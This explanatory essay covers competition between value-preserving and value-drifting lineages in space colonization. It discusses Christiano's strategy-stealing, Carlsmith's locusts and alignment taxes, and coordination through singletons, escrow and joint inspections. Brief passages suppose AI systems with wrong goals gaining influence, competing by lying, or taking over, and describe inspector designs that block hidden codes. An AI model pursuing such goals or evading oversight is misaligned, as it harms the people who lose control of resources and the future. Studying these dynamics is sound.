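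Colonists can use resources to go faster at any stage, but the benefit shrinks as space fills up. Early in the race, a slightly faster probe can found a colony with billions of descendants. Shulman therefore expects the Eudaimonians to burn resources for speed at first too, wherever doing so would leave more resources to support happy lives in the end. Near the end of the race, few unclaimed places remain. Colonists at the last oases would have nothing left to race for, and Shulman thinks the Eudaimonians could cut back on wasteful speed-ups well before then.

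Geometry strengthens this argument, because about half the volume of a sphere lies in the outer fifth of its radius. About half of all reachable galaxies are therefore among the last that settlers would reach, where they have the least reason to burn resources. Locusts who value expansion for its own sake might still burn theirs. Shulman imagines them dismantling whole solar systems for a one-in-10-trillion chance of catching up with the front, but this would waste only the Locusts' own share.

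A reader of Shulman's post objected that mutations might produce probes that never switched to making anyone happy, and that these probes might do better at the front. Shulman had already pointed to error correction, and in a race with few stops a rare mutant would also have little time to multiply. But colonists could still deliberately redesign their probes and get the new values wrong.

The same reader objected that if captured oases are hard to defend, everyone might have to devote all their resources to attack and defence. Shulman replied that interstellar distances are large. A threat might spoil very long-term plans, such as extracting a system's energy slowly over trillions of years, but the owners could use the energy quickly instead. Using it quickly could be an enormous sacrifice, because computers need less energy to erase each bit as the universe around them cools. Ord calculates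 that waiting 500 billion years could allow up to a trillion times as much computation from the same energy, if hardware can work at such low temperatures. Even if Eudaimonians kept half the galaxies, having to hurry might lose them nearly all the happy lives those galaxies could have supported.

In *Space races*, Anders Sandberg assumes that defence succeeds. An owner who can turn matter into energy can threaten to waste its resources before an invader takes them, which would leave the invader with a net loss. This threat should deter invaders who want the resources, but not those who only want the owner gone.

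### How many doublings are possible

The amount of matter also limits how far a growth advantage can compound. The article *Observable universe* puts the ordinary matter in the part of the universe visible from Earth at about 1.5 × 10^53 kilograms. A lineage that started with one kilogram and doubled its holdings each time would own all of it after about 176 doublings, since

2^176 ≈ 10^53.

Over 176 doublings, a lineage that grows 1% more slowly ends up 3.4 times smaller than its rival, with about 23% of their combined holdings. If it grows 10% more slowly, it ends up about 200,000 times smaller.

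The starting and finishing points matter little. The region that Ord says we can still affect is about a twentieth of the observable volume, so ending the race there removes only four or five doublings. Two lineages that each began with a planet the size of Mercury would have about 98 doublings ahead of them, and a 1% penalty would leave one lineage half the size of the other.

This bound applies to growth into unclaimed resources, but not to the later replacement of those who already hold them. Suppose that in a full economy that has stopped growing, every computer comes up for renewal once a century, and each round of renewal raises the ratio of B's holdings to A's by 1%. After 1,000 rounds, or 100,000 years, that ratio will have grown about 21,000-fold. The smallest stars can burn for trillions of years, so there is enough time for this to happen.

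The isolation of galaxy groups would also limit replacement. After 150 billion years, B could no longer take over a group that A held alone, however competitive B became elsewhere. Groups they shared would stay open to this competition unless secure property or an agreement ended it.

### Two stops or thousands

Hanson's settlers move from star to star because each colony needs local resources to launch the next. Armstrong and Sandberg argue that this pattern imitates exploration on Earth and is unnecessary in space. A probe already coasting through space can reach a far galaxy almost as easily as a near one, and a zigzag route with many stops takes longer.

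"Eternity in Six Hours" describes a plan in which machines take Mercury apart in about 31 years and turn it into a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun. The swarm then powers launchers that fire probes directly at every galaxy within reach. Probes traveling at 99% of light speed could reach about 4.1 billion galaxies, and the plan sends 40 to each to allow for collisions with dust. On arrival, a surviving probe builds its own swarm and launches more probes at the stars around it. If the self-copying machines weigh 30 grams, even the most demanding version of the plan needs only six hours of the energy that the first swarm collects. If they weighed 500 tons, it would need up to 11,400 years' worth.

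In the extreme case, a colony is at most two steps from the culture that launched the first probes. Armstrong and Sandberg conclude that the evolution towards wasteful expansion that Hanson describes would have far less opportunity to occur. A trait that produces 1% more settlers per generation gains only 2% on its rivals in two generations.

Direct launches limit the evolution of new values, but they don't protect slow probes. Sandberg calculates that over a billion light-years, a speed advantage of one part in a billion saves about a year of travel. If the first probe to arrive claims the galaxy, a slower lineage can lose it in a single generation. The competitors that launched the fastest probes would win, with whatever values they held at launch. They could include a lineage that carried its values in a few billionths of a gram.

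More than two stops can also be useful, because a coasting probe gradually loses speed relative to the galaxies it passes as space expands. *Space races* reports that a probe launched once at half of light speed can reach galaxies that are now about 4 billion light-years away. Stopping every billion years to accelerate again extends this to about 7.5 billion. Over 100 billion years, the probe would make about 100 stops. This is far fewer than the hundreds of millions that 20-light-year hops would require, but slow checks at each stop could still add a significant delay. A lineage could also do some of its checking in flight, when the probe is mostly idle.

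Gathering nearby resources before a long flight can also help. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80% of a solar system's resources launches at once at 83% of light speed and covers 200 light-years in about 240 years. Its poorer rival could initially reach only 55% of light speed. If the rival first spends some years capturing neighbouring systems and then pools their energy for the long flight, it can arrive after 214 years. It loses if it gathers for less than 7 years or more than 40. This strategy adds a round of local settlement before the flight, but doesn't require endless stops to settle and relaunch.

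The essay *Relativistic Colonization* argues that competition would bring back the wasteful race in another form. A probe could gather material and copy itself during the flight, so that its copies could reach all parts of a galaxy at once. A probe that coasted inertly and arrived 10,000 years earlier could have spread at most 10,000 light-years by then, in a galaxy that might be 100,000 light-years across. The self-copying probes could also house whole societies, which would keep inventing ways to go faster. On a flight of a billion light-years at 99% of light speed, about 140 million years would pass on board, leaving plenty of time for values to drift.

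A commenter pointed out that a moving probe must either accelerate the material to its own speed or stop to collect it, and both take a lot of energy. The essay's author thought stops could be rare enough to keep the average speed above 90% of light speed, and agreed that probes would then compete to stop as rarely as possible. If so, the fastest probes would get most of their energy at a few stops, much like the long-range plans they are supposed to outcompete.

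Dust could undermine the case for direct launches. Armstrong and Sandberg admit that if space contained ten times as many large dust particles as they assume, leaving the Local Group would become difficult. Settlers might then have to take shorter hops instead.

### How much is worth burning for speed

Putting more resources into speed soon adds little speed. In Sandberg's basic model, a group turns part of its resources into probes and converts the rest into launch energy with perfect efficiency. If half becomes probes, they leave at 87% of light speed. If only a tenth becomes probes, they leave at 99.5%, so the group gives up four-fifths of its probes to go 15% faster.

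Sandberg concludes that even extremely fast expansion would use only a very small part of the resources within the colonists' reach. He allows two exceptions. Colonists might send huge numbers of probes to get a few through a region so dangerous that almost all are lost. Rivals already at the highest practical speed might launch extra probes as "lottery tickets", each with a small chance of arriving first.

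In recent comments on a post by Wei Dai, one participant endorsed an argument written by a language model. According to the argument, each small gain in speed takes exponentially more energy, so colonists who failed to coordinate would have to turn almost all nearby matter and energy into propulsion. The first half of this is broadly right. Going from 99% to 99.9% of light speed takes 3.5 times as much energy per kilogram, and a probe that brakes with its own rocket also needs more fuel, which makes it heavier at launch.

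Whether this uses up most of the available resources depends on the size of the original bill. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for 4.1 billion galaxies, extended to higher speeds with their assumptions about antimatter rockets and dust, gives roughly these figures:

| Launch speed, as a share of light speed | Delay behind light over a billion light-years | Probes needed per galaxy | Time to collect the energy from one Sun |
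|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10 million years | 40 | 2.3 hours |
| 99.9% | 1 million years | 17,000 | 3 years |
| 99.99% | 100,000 years | 200 billion | 800 million years |

Three years of sunlight would give racers a lead of 9 million years over a billion light-years, so they would have good reason to travel at 99.9% of the speed of light. The next step up in speed would take far more energy, mostly because of dust. A faster probe hits each grain harder, so smaller and more common grains can destroy it. Its chance of surviving a long flight falls exponentially, so racers would have to launch many more probes, though better shielding would reduce the number. The energy for each probe rises only about 600-fold from the top row of the table to the bottom.

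Even the bottom row doesn't support the argument's conclusion. A galaxy with 100 billion stars like the Sun emits that much energy in about three days. Relativity and dust would make it pointless to go beyond some speed, but colonists could reach that speed without using up most of a galaxy.

Another participant, who had spent time on the question, noted that Hanson's papers never estimate what fraction of resources a race would waste. The papers are compatible with a race that wastes less than a millionth of them, for example if colonists used only the starlight emitted during the race. This participant had once thought Hanson was probably right that an uncoordinated race would waste most of the galaxy's resources, but now put the chance at about 30%.

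The participant who had endorsed the energy argument then offered a different reason for waste, which was that colonists could send more ships instead of faster ones. In this toy model, two players each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. Each player's share of the second galaxy equals its share of the total spending, so player A ends up with

(0.5 − a) + a/(a + b),

where a and b are the amounts that A and its rival spend. Each does best by spending 0.25, half of what it owns. They then split the second galaxy evenly, as they could have done for nothing, and have wasted a quarter of the two galaxies between them. If long-range flights were practical only between fairly close galaxies, and settlers could turn stars into energy quickly, the same contest could recur at each new frontier.

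The waste in this model comes from assuming that a player who doubles its spending also doubles its odds of winning. That resembles Sandberg's lottery tickets, where each extra probe is another chance to arrive first. If doubling the spending improved the odds only from 50:50 to 51:49, each player would spend about 3% of what it owned. Nobody in the discussion had an estimate of how much extra ships would affect the result.

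## Can agents with fixed goals copy the fast strategy and spend later?

In the contest for a second galaxy, each player does best by spending half of what it owns, whatever it plans to do with its winnings. A player that wants concert halls and a player that wants copies of itself would buy the same number of ships. Strategy stealing generalizes from cases like this. If the best way to gain resources doesn't depend on their eventual use, an agent can copy its most successful rival, keep up, and spend on what it values once the race is over. *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* calls this the "convergent preemptive colonization argument". If it holds, selection does little to favor some values over others.

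### Why patient agents gather resources like their rivals

AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano set out the argument in *Why might the future be good?* (2013), in response to the fear that evolution favours selfishness and will eventually eliminate empathy. Suppose one agent wants to fill the universe with happy people and another wants to fill it with copies of itself. The first would defend itself and gather resources exactly as its rival does, or join others to stop the rival, so that it had a large share to spend later. It would be foolish to start making people happy while the second spread unopposed.

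Christiano observes, however, that organizations that value expansion for its own sake have been able to expand aggressively, while others have found it hard to grow without compromising their values. He attributes this to two limitations of the agents that have existed so far. First, animals and people rarely work backwards from distant goals. They follow drives with nearby aims, so the creatures that multiplied were mostly those whose drives led them to multiply. Second, they pass on their values unreliably. Parents can't choose what their children will want, and as a foundation hires more people, its values gradually shift toward those of the people available for hire. As a result, even a far-sighted founder had no reliable way to hand a long plan to the next generation.

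The 2013 argument therefore applies to agents that care about the distant future, can expand purely as a means to other goals, and can make successors that share their values. Among such agents, Christiano expects selection to favour only patience. Patient investors end up with more wealth, and people who care what government looks like in 100 years will use their influence to shape that rather than to win today. People's wishes for the far future seem to him mostly altruistic, so he expects the future to be much more altruistic than the present.

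A commenter on the essay objected that agents that plan far ahead and keep their values fixed might be too inefficient to survive against minds with other designs, even if they could survive without rivals. Christiano replied that a competitor unable to reason about the future would be weak in the long run, and could win only by doing something irreversible, such as killing everyone else. His reply addresses rivals that can't plan, but lineage B can plan as well as A and just doesn't care what its successors value.

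In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), Christiano applied the idea to AI. The assumption is that if people start with about the same resources as an AI with the wrong goals, they can match any strategy it uses to gain influence over the distant future and gain about as much themselves. This covers only "flexible influence", meaning resources that people could later use however they chose. Wei Dai replied that equal influence might not give people what they want if timing matters, and that they might not understand a rival's strategy well enough to copy it. Christiano answered that they wouldn't need to choose the strategy themselves, because they could tell a capable AI to make money and keep them in control of it.

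The name comes from a proof about games such as noughts and crosses, where both players have the same moves and an extra mark never hurts. Suppose the second player had a strategy that always won. The first player could put a mark anywhere, then pretend to be second and follow the same strategy. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible, so the second player has no such strategy. The proof fails if one player has a move that the other can't make, or would hate to make.

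Waiting to spend also takes discipline. In response to Shulman's story of the Eudaimonians and the Locusts, Hanson agreed that colonists who held much of the early frontier could end up with much of the resources left over from the race. But they would have to compete as aggressively as everyone else, and use an oasis for their own purposes only once it was too far behind the frontier to affect the race. He said this requires "a lot of foresight and self-control". Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe isn't the same problem as finding a human with that much patience. This is a good answer for a probe with fixed instructions, but a lineage that keeps redesigning itself has to preserve its patience as well as its goals through every redesign.

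In *The Future of Darwinism*, Tomasik (2013) accepts that far-sighted altruists could remain competitive but doubts that their patience would put them ahead. Companies and rich people already have strong influence over governments, and he doesn't see how thinking a million years ahead would help anyone displace them. Selfish people who expected to live for billions of years would be just as patient. Tomasik also expects competition to remove some of the emotions behind today's altruism, leaving altruists a minority among strategic agents. These doubts weaken Christiano's hopeful forecast more than they weaken strategy stealing itself, which only requires patient agents to keep up with their competitors.

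Tomasik's remarks on value drift raise a more serious problem for this strategy. Human values change considerably over time, even though evolution puts little pressure on them today, apart from cases such as Catholic teaching against birth control or the Shakers' ban on having children. He therefore expects the values of agents in the year 2500 to look very different from ours, even if altruists remain influential. If so, an altruist could match every rival's growth and still leave its resources to successors with different values.

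### Two problems that look alike

Carlsmith distinguishes between the work agents do, the values that direct it, and the things those values are about. If parents hire a guard to protect their children, the guard does the work, the parents' values direct it, and the children are what those values are about. Carlsmith expects human workers to be hopelessly uncompetitive with advanced AI, but human values could still compete if AI systems worked on people's behalf.

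Two kinds of "alignment tax" could make it harder for agents with fixed goals to copy the fast strategy. The first arises if an AI is harder to aim at goodness than at something easy to measure, such as clicks. Technical alignment research tries to remove this tax. The second comes from the content of the values. An AI that faithfully obeys its owners' rule against lying may lose to one whose owners have no such rule. Carlsmith mentions the paper *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) in connection with a common intuition that something frightening would remain even if researchers solved alignment. He thinks the cleanest way to state that worry is that the second kind of tax would remain.

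He also distinguishes two ways competition can go wrong, which he thinks writers too often conflate. In a negative-sum race, everybody ends up worse off than they could have been. For example, two countries build huge arsenals because each fears the other, though both would rather have small ones and spend the savings elsewhere. The toy contest for a galaxy is another example. Everyone in such a race would prefer a slower one, so a reliable agreement would solve the problem.

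When strategy stealing fails, one side's values put it at a disadvantage, so the division of resources shifts toward the other side. The winning side has no reason to agree to stop. Carlsmith is optimistic about avoiding many negative-sum races but much less optimistic about avoiding these failures.

How much a failure matters depends partly on whether it sets the losing side back once or repeatedly. Suppose people and a single-minded AI each own half the world's wealth, and people set aside a fifth of theirs for the distant future. If that fund grows as fast as the AI's holdings, it will always be a fifth as large. Christiano considers this kind of gap a one-time advantage for the AI and thinks the logic of strategy stealing still holds. Wei Dai replied that a one-time advantage could still lose people much of the universe's potential value. In this example, it reduces their share from a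 half to a sixth. If people instead spent a fifth of their income each year and reinvested the rest, they would start level with the AI but grow a fifth more slowly. Once the AI had doubled its wealth about 12 times, they would be further behind than with the separate fund, and the gap would keep widening.

### Agents that want to burn what they win

A paperclip maximizer, the stock example of an AI with a pointless goal, wants to turn galaxies into paperclips. Burning a galaxy for fuel is a loss to it, just as it is to a music lover, so the two could agree to burn less. An agent has no such reason to hold back if it is like the locusts Carlsmith imagines, which burn all of each galaxy they reach to get to the next one slightly sooner.

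Whether music lovers should copy the locusts depends on how many new galaxies they win by burning each one. If they win two each time, and the race has ten steps, music lovers who start with one galaxy will burn 1,023 and finish with 1,024. Copying the locusts is then worthwhile, though it destroys about half of the galaxies the music lovers reach. If they win an average of only 1.1 for each galaxy burned, they will keep about 9% of what they reach in a long race. If they win exactly one, they will finish with a single galaxy however far they travel. They might as well stop at the first and play music, but then the locusts get everything beyond it.

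The last case resembles the leading edge of Hanson's race, where selection pushes settlers towards founding one new colony from each oasis. Strategy stealing would then work worst where competition was fiercest, and the disadvantage would recur at every stop. The disadvantage matters much less if speed takes as few resources as Armstrong and Sandberg calculate, because locusts would then gain hardly any extra speed by burning a whole galaxy.

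Carlsmith admits that locusts are "a little cheat-sy" as an example because he can pick, from all possible values, the ones that good values would do worst against. Competition might never produce them. Shulman doubted that many people would support the huge mobilization of resources needed to launch the first probes if the aim was to create locusts, whereas probes that later built something valuable could attract backers. An audience member at Carlsmith's talk suggested that any locusts would start out as half-locusts, which still have other aims. Carlsmith thought this would weaken the problem but not remove it, since competition would still favour the more locust-like among them. He also doubts that competitiveness can be measured on a single scale. A shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land, so the fastest settlers may not win every kind of contest.

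A commenter on Carlsmith's *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"* on LessWrong put the chance of defence dominance in space at about 80%, so that doing nothing about locusts would lose only about 20% of the future's value on average. The commenter's one major counterargument was that the most efficient structures in space might be too slow to dodge an attack. The estimate also assumes that the music lovers are first to reach a fair share of the resources, since defence doesn't help an agent that arrives second.

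The same commenter proposed vacuum decay as another failure, about as serious as locusts. In this hypothetical event, a region of space drops to a lower energy state and the change spreads outwards, destroying everything in its path. The commenter thought it perhaps 40% likely that agents in our universe could trigger it. If they could, an agent with very few resources might ruin everybody else's plans, and nobody who wanted the universe to last would gain by copying that agent.

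### Rules, dependants and cruel methods

Carlsmith's other examples are lying, cheating and stealing, which a paperclip maximizer might do where a good agent would refuse. If A turns down a single fraud that would have made it 1% richer, it stays 1% behind. But if it refuses a practice that would raise its growth rate every year, the loss compounds, as it does when an agent pays for checks on its successors.

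Honesty can also be a competitive advantage. Millidge, in *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* (December 2025), argues that competition produced many human moral rules, because groups that cooperate overpower individuals who fight one another. On this account, "thou shalt not steal" is a rule of thumb that saves people from calculating each time whether they would get away with it. When cheating becomes common, everyone else also has a reason to specialize in stopping it.

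For this to work, Millidge says, many agents must have roughly equal power, gain from trade, meet repeatedly and remember who cheated. They must also lack the computing power to work out exactly when cheating would benefit them, or they wouldn't need general rules. An em economy could meet most of these conditions, since copies of the same lawyer would share a reputation. The edge of an interstellar settlement seems much less likely to meet them, because colonists there may never meet the same neighbour twice. A ban on cheating might therefore help A in a city but slow it down at the frontier.

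Carlsmith argues that the success of liberal economies and democracies, which people sometimes cite in answer to worries about ruthless rivals, is limited evidence because it covers about a century and only a few of the possible political systems. He lists a separate failure, which is that some values may be easier to spread by persuasion than others. This advantage would compound for as long as each new convert could persuade others.

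Dependants are another possible weakness. An agent that cares about biological humans has to protect them, while its rivals don't. Suppose A spends a tenth of its initial income on this, and the amount never rises. A grows more slowly at first, but the spending soon becomes trivial relative to its income. A then stays about 10% smaller than an identical rival with no dependants, rather than falling further behind. But if every colony has to house humans, or every ship has to carry them, A loses ground again at each stop. A founder who wants humans to live among the stars could avoid most of these repeated losses by sending only machines and information until the race is over. Even then, an enemy could threaten the humans at home to extract concessions.

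The harm done by winning methods is harder to postpone. If the most competitive strategy involves suffering, exploitation or tyranny, an agent that hates those things can copy it and stay just as competitive, but still fail by its own standards. The harm also grows with the lineage, because a larger operation mistreats more minds. Tomasik notes that suffering seems to be an important part of rapid learning, so workers might suffer even if nobody intends to hurt them.

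Whether A should copy such methods depends on how it weighs good against bad. A founder that adds them up might accept an ugly race if a happy period a thousand times longer followed it. A founder that thinks some acts are wrong whatever their results couldn't accept that, and would have to grow by other means or stay out of the race.

### The time it takes to reflect

Agents that don't stop to think might gain an advantage even when they are making mistakes by their own standards. Carlsmith imagines an agent that adopts a strategy full of suffering without thinking about it, though it would be horrified if it did. Hanson (2021), in *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea*, attacks proposals that humanity should settle what is valuable before starting any irreversible project, such as colonizing space. The proposed periods of reflection range from "centuries (or more)" to perhaps a million years.

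A pause of this kind causes a one-time loss, but that loss can be enormous. In an economy that doubles every three weeks, an agent that paused for a year would fall behind by a factor of about 170,000. In space, a lineage that paused for a long time would lose almost nothing unless it had a rival close by, in which case it would lose nearly everything.

Most reflection doesn't require delaying expansion, though. A lineage could launch its probes first, then take a million years to decide what orders to send them. Flexible influence is useful because its owner doesn't need to know yet what it will be used for.

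Agents can't postpone questions that the outcome of the race will settle, such as whether to colonize at all and which methods to use. A mistake on these questions might be permanent. The commenter who raised vacuum decay also warned that a rush to launch probes could disadvantage people who wanted to reflect, and could make it harder to establish safeguards everywhere. An agent that skips these questions gains a head start, but a careful agent's delay keeps growing only if new questions of this kind arise at every stage.

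### When accepting drift makes sense

Drift differs from the other failures because it also seems to hurt the lineage that skips its checks. That lineage gains resources, but they go to successors that may not share its founder's aims. Whether the founder should want to skip the checks depends on how much the lineage gains and how many successors stop sharing those aims.

Suppose that skipping the checks makes A's lineage larger by a fraction g in each round of copying, compared with a lineage whose checks work perfectly. A fraction d of the music lovers drift in each round and never return to music. The number of music lovers then changes, relative to the checked lineage, by a factor of

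(1 + g)(1 − d)

in each round. If this is above 1, skipping the checks produces more music lovers than checking does. For small numbers, that means g has to be larger than d. With g at 1%, 100 rounds give these results:

| Music lovers that drift in each round | Music lovers, compared with the checked lineage | Whole lineage, compared with the checked lineage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.4 times as many | 2.7 times as large |
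| 1% | 1% fewer | 2.7 times as large |
| 10% | One for every 14,000 | 2.7 times as large |

In the top row, a founder who cares only about music should stop checking. If the rate of drift is lower than the growth rate lost to checks, preserving values perfectly gives the founder less of what they want. In the bottom row, skipping the checks leaves almost none of what the founder wanted, even though the lineage grows much larger.

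When its lineage might otherwise die out, an agent has reason to accept successors whose values may have drifted, since they are better than none. But the threat can return in every round, as it does for brain emulations that accept one risky alteration after another.

The founder might also value successors that have drifted. If it counts each as worth 1% of a music lover, the unchecked lineage in the bottom row is still worth less than 3% of the checked one after 100 rounds. After about 463 rounds, the unchecked lineage would be 100 times as large, and its drifted members alone would be worth as much as all the music lovers in the checked lineage. A very patient founder that placed a small value on drifted successors could therefore choose growth, if there was room for a lineage that large. A founder that expected some successors to do things it hated would have a reason to keep checking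 however long the race lasted.

If every competing lineage cares about its own values, the pressure to skip checks is a negative-sum race. Each would drop its checks to keep up with the others, though all would prefer an agreement to keep them. A lineage like B lacks this reason to want an agreement, because it doesn't count drift as a loss. But B is easier to bargain with than a locust. It objects to checks only because they reduce its growth, so a rival could in principle compensate it for adopting them.

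Christiano thinks far-sighted agents would rarely be in B's position. He writes that even a parent who valued diversity or freedom of choice would want its children to share those values, because otherwise those values might last only one generation.

Hanson describes agents for whom B's indifference would make sense. In *On Evolved Values* (2021), he predicts that enough further evolution would produce descendants who know that they simply value having more descendants. Humans pursue that end through a mess of habits and desires, and he thinks a simple, explicit aim would work better in varied and changing environments. A patient music lover would also realize that it needs descendants, so the two agents might act alike for a long time. But the music lover would see a successor that multiplies well and dislikes music as a loss, while Hanson's agent would see it as a success.

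A commenter on Carlsmith's talk distinguished two things people call values. One is a strategy by which an entity survives and spreads, such as an animal's instincts, and the other is a goal that may have nothing to do with survival. Strategy stealing changes an agent's values in the first sense as soon as it copies a rival, but the agent can copy the whole strategy and still keep its goal.

Selection can favor accepting drift even if doing so is rational for nobody. In the last column of the table, the unchecked lineage is 2.7 times as large whatever the rate of drift. Its founder may have wanted descendants of any kind, underestimated the danger, or never thought about it. Christiano worries that people could make versions of the last two mistakes by handing their resources to an AI with the wrong goals because it seems like a good idea at the time. They would do better by their own values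 to drop out of the competition, since handing over their resources increases that AI's share of the future.

B also doesn't need to protect its indifference. Some of its descendants may come to love music and guard that love, but if guarding it slows them down, they will become a smaller part of the lineage. Hanson says people who choose not to compete for descendants should expect the same decline. They can be content to achieve their present values with their present resources, but tendencies like theirs will make up less and less of future behaviour.

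B does have to worry about one kind of drift, which is successors losing interest in growing. If 2% of them do so in each round, a 1% gain from skipping checks isn't enough, and the part of B that still grows will fall behind a lineage that checks. Hanson warns against mistaking the spread of one trait for evolutionary success. Someone who makes purple more popular is still losing if the rest of what they pass on is dying out, and purple will eventually fade too. Likewise, carelessness about values can spread only among successors that keep growing. B therefore has to remove the idle ones, which it can do by measuring their output, whereas A has to find out what its successors want.

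## Can rivals agree to stop, or safely ignore the race?

Assadi describes three conditions under which lineage A wouldn't have to match B. A world government could order every lineage to check its successors, which would remove B's advantage. Without a government, A, B and their neighbours might agree to the same rule and enforce it on one another. If resources were much easier to hold than to take, A could keep its computers and stars, go on checking its copies, and ignore how fast B grew.

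A world government, an agreement or a strong defence might each be enough. The first two stop B from taking its shortcut. A strong defence leaves B free to take it, but B's growth then does little harm to A. None of the three guarantees a good result, because a world government might care more about growth than about music, and a perfectly secure lineage's values could still drift.

### The chance that all three are missing

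Assadi uses the three conditions to set a lower bound on the probability of an evolutionary future:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others).

Suppose, purely for illustration, that someone puts the first probability at 0.7, the second at 0.5 and the third at 0.4. Then

0.7 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.14,

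and that person should give an evolutionary future a probability of at least 14%. The word "given" matters because the failures may go together. A world too distrustful to form a government would probably also struggle to make treaties. If that raised the second figure to 0.8, the bound would rise to about 22%.

Assadi gives no figures, but he argues that anyone who dismisses an evolutionary future must be very confident that at least one of the conditions will hold. A person could bring the bound below 1% by being almost certain of one condition, or fairly confident of each of the three, since three 20% chances of failure multiply to 0.8%.

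The formula assumes that an evolutionary future is inevitable if all three conditions are missing. This may be wrong because colonists may be able to carry their values with almost no loss of speed, and the race may end before a small handicap matters. A 50% chance of avoiding that future for such reasons would cut the 14% estimate to 7%. Assadi also lowers the estimate to account for the chance that extinction or an AI takeover comes first. If that chance were 20%, the original 14% would fall to about 11%.

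The conditions also have to last. Assadi notes that a world government that ruled for a million years and then broke up would have lasted for only a tiny part of the time Earth can support life.

### One authority over everyone

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) says a singleton can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain, including taxes and the allocation of territory. It could use these powers to change what competition rewards. If checking its successors slowed a lineage's growth by 1%, a tax that slowed unchecked lineages by 2% would put the lineage that checks ahead. In space, a singleton could allocate star systems before anyone set out, so that no one would gain anything by arriving first.

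Bostrom's definition covers much more than governments. A dictator or a democratic world republic could qualify, and so could a superintelligent machine that enforced a few background rules and otherwise stayed out of sight. Even a moral code might qualify if it required followers to favour one another and everyone could see who complied, because outsiders would then have a reason to join. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent colonies were within reach.

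Assadi considers both voluntary and violent routes to a world government. Countries might gradually give real powers to bodies like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which today has to rely on offering or withholding help with civilian nuclear power. Or one country might outgrow all the others. Britain's share of world output rose from about 1% to about 15% after the industrial revolution began there, and a similar acceleration could take a country that already has 15% to about 95%.

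Emulations would make such a government easier to staff. Shulman imagines an army, a bureaucracy and a police force of billions of regularly reset copies of trusted minds, with perhaps one copy watching each of the other residents. They could enforce limits on copying and risky alterations, which would relieve the pressure on emulations to risk their values.

Bostrom thinks that a singleton is more likely than not to form eventually, partly because human societies have grown from bands into states and international organizations. Assadi points out, however, that no state has ever ruled the whole world. Better surveillance and lie detection would make a singleton easier to create, while cryptography might make it harder.

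### Why rational rivals may fail to agree

In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya, Turkey, found a way to prevent overfishing without relying on the state. Assadi recounts that they limited the number of licences, divided the water into numbered spots, drew lots for them, and moved one spot along each day. They also did their own monitoring, which was fairly easy because anyone who took the wrong spot would meet the person whose turn it was.

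Lineages with secret projects and distant colonies would find this harder. Assadi draws on the political scientist James Fearon's work on war to explain two obstacles that can prevent a deal even when everyone is rational.

One obstacle to agreement is private information. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100, and a war would destroy 20 of that, leaving 80 for the winner. If both believe the first state has a 60% chance of winning, war is worth 48 to the first and 32 to the second. Both would do better with any peaceful division that gives the first state between 48 and 68. But if each has secret weapons and puts its own chance of winning at 70%, each values war at 56. Satisfying both would then take at least 112, and there is only 100 to divide.

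They could solve this by telling each other the truth, but that may be dangerous. A country can't easily prove that its missiles would survive a surprise attack without helping an enemy find them. B would have a similar problem if it had to keep its successors' designs secret while proving to A that it was checking them.

The other obstacle is that promises are hard to enforce. Suppose the two states agree on the odds and divide the territory 60 to 40. The first state is now stronger and may later demand more. It can promise not to, but no court can enforce that promise, so the second state may prefer to fight while it still has a 40% chance of winning. Promises to wait are especially weak in a race to settle space. A lineage that launches a year early may gain a lead its rivals can never close, and they can punish only whatever it leaves behind.

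Greater wealth might help rivals agree to peace. A person whose satisfaction rises with the logarithm of wealth would risk losing nine-tenths of it in a war with even odds only if winning would multiply it more than tenfold. At the same odds, an agent that wanted as many copies of itself as possible would fight for any gain larger than the possible loss. Assadi warns that the human tendency to become satisfied is a feature of present psychology and may change. If competition favours agents with unlimited appetites, there will be fewer peaceful deals that rivals prefer to fighting.

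### Deposits, robots and joint inspections

One remedy is escrow, in which each side deposits something valuable and loses it for cheating. Assadi takes the idea from a proposal for climate treaties. If cheating gains a country 30 and the deposit is 50, the country does better to comply whenever the chance of detection is above 60%. Cryptographic services can hold the deposit without a banker whom both sides trust, though Assadi notes that their typical uses so far are ransomware and other crimes. Escrow could not deter a side from cheating to reach a galaxy first, because no deposit left on Earth could be worth as much as the galaxy.

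Rivals might also build robots together to enforce their agreement. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from Forethought, which researches the long-term effects of advanced AI, describes a larger version in which two countries give all their military and law-enforcement AI systems the goal of upholding a treaty. Each country would verify that the other's systems were loyal to the treaty. According to the essay, this is possible in principle if people learn to read an AI's internal workings well enough. Assadi is more doubtful about joint engineering between enemies, and cites the rigged inspection program that won the Underhanded C Contest.

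Shulman's joint inspection teams address both obstacles to bargaining. Two rival states, each run by copies of its own superorganism, contribute copies to every team. The inspectors run inside an open-source program that protects them from tampering, and all examine the same sensor feeds. Each inspector has an independent way to warn the outside world, so the others can't silence an honest one. Their messages are short and public to prevent hidden codes. The teams also regularly revert to saved states, so they forget what they have seen. A country can therefore show its missiles to an enemy's inspectors without the enemy learning where they are. Shulman suggests that such a coalition could grow into a singleton by adding members and extending the inspections.

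The program could still contain a hidden flaw, and a host country could fake the sensor data or hide a laboratory where no team goes. Inspectors would also find it harder to judge values than to count missiles. To enforce a rule that everyone check their successors, they would have to tell serious checks from sham ones, and might have to repeat much of the work. A limit on the number of computers each lineage could run would be easier to inspect and would remove most of what B gains by skipping its checks.

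### Why an agreement would have to come early

All these arrangements need someone who can catch or punish cheats. Hanson argues that this will be possible in space only for a limited time. While the economy near Earth is still growing or inventing quickly, people there can send richer and better-equipped expeditions to overrun colonists who break the rules. Once growth and invention slow, the colonists' ships will be about as good as any sent after them.

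Suppose rule-breakers leave at 99% of light speed, and nobody sets out after them for 100 years. Pursuers at 99.9% of light speed would need about 11,000 years to catch up. If 99% were the highest practical speed, they would never catch up. Even a radio message offering a pardon would take 9,900 years to arrive, and the reply would take just as long. Weapons fired from far behind might miss, because the colonists could change course unpredictably.

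Hanson concludes that once enough colonists with varied habits are far enough away and moving fast enough, no central authority can reward or punish them. Any coordination strong enough to prevent the race must therefore be in place before then.

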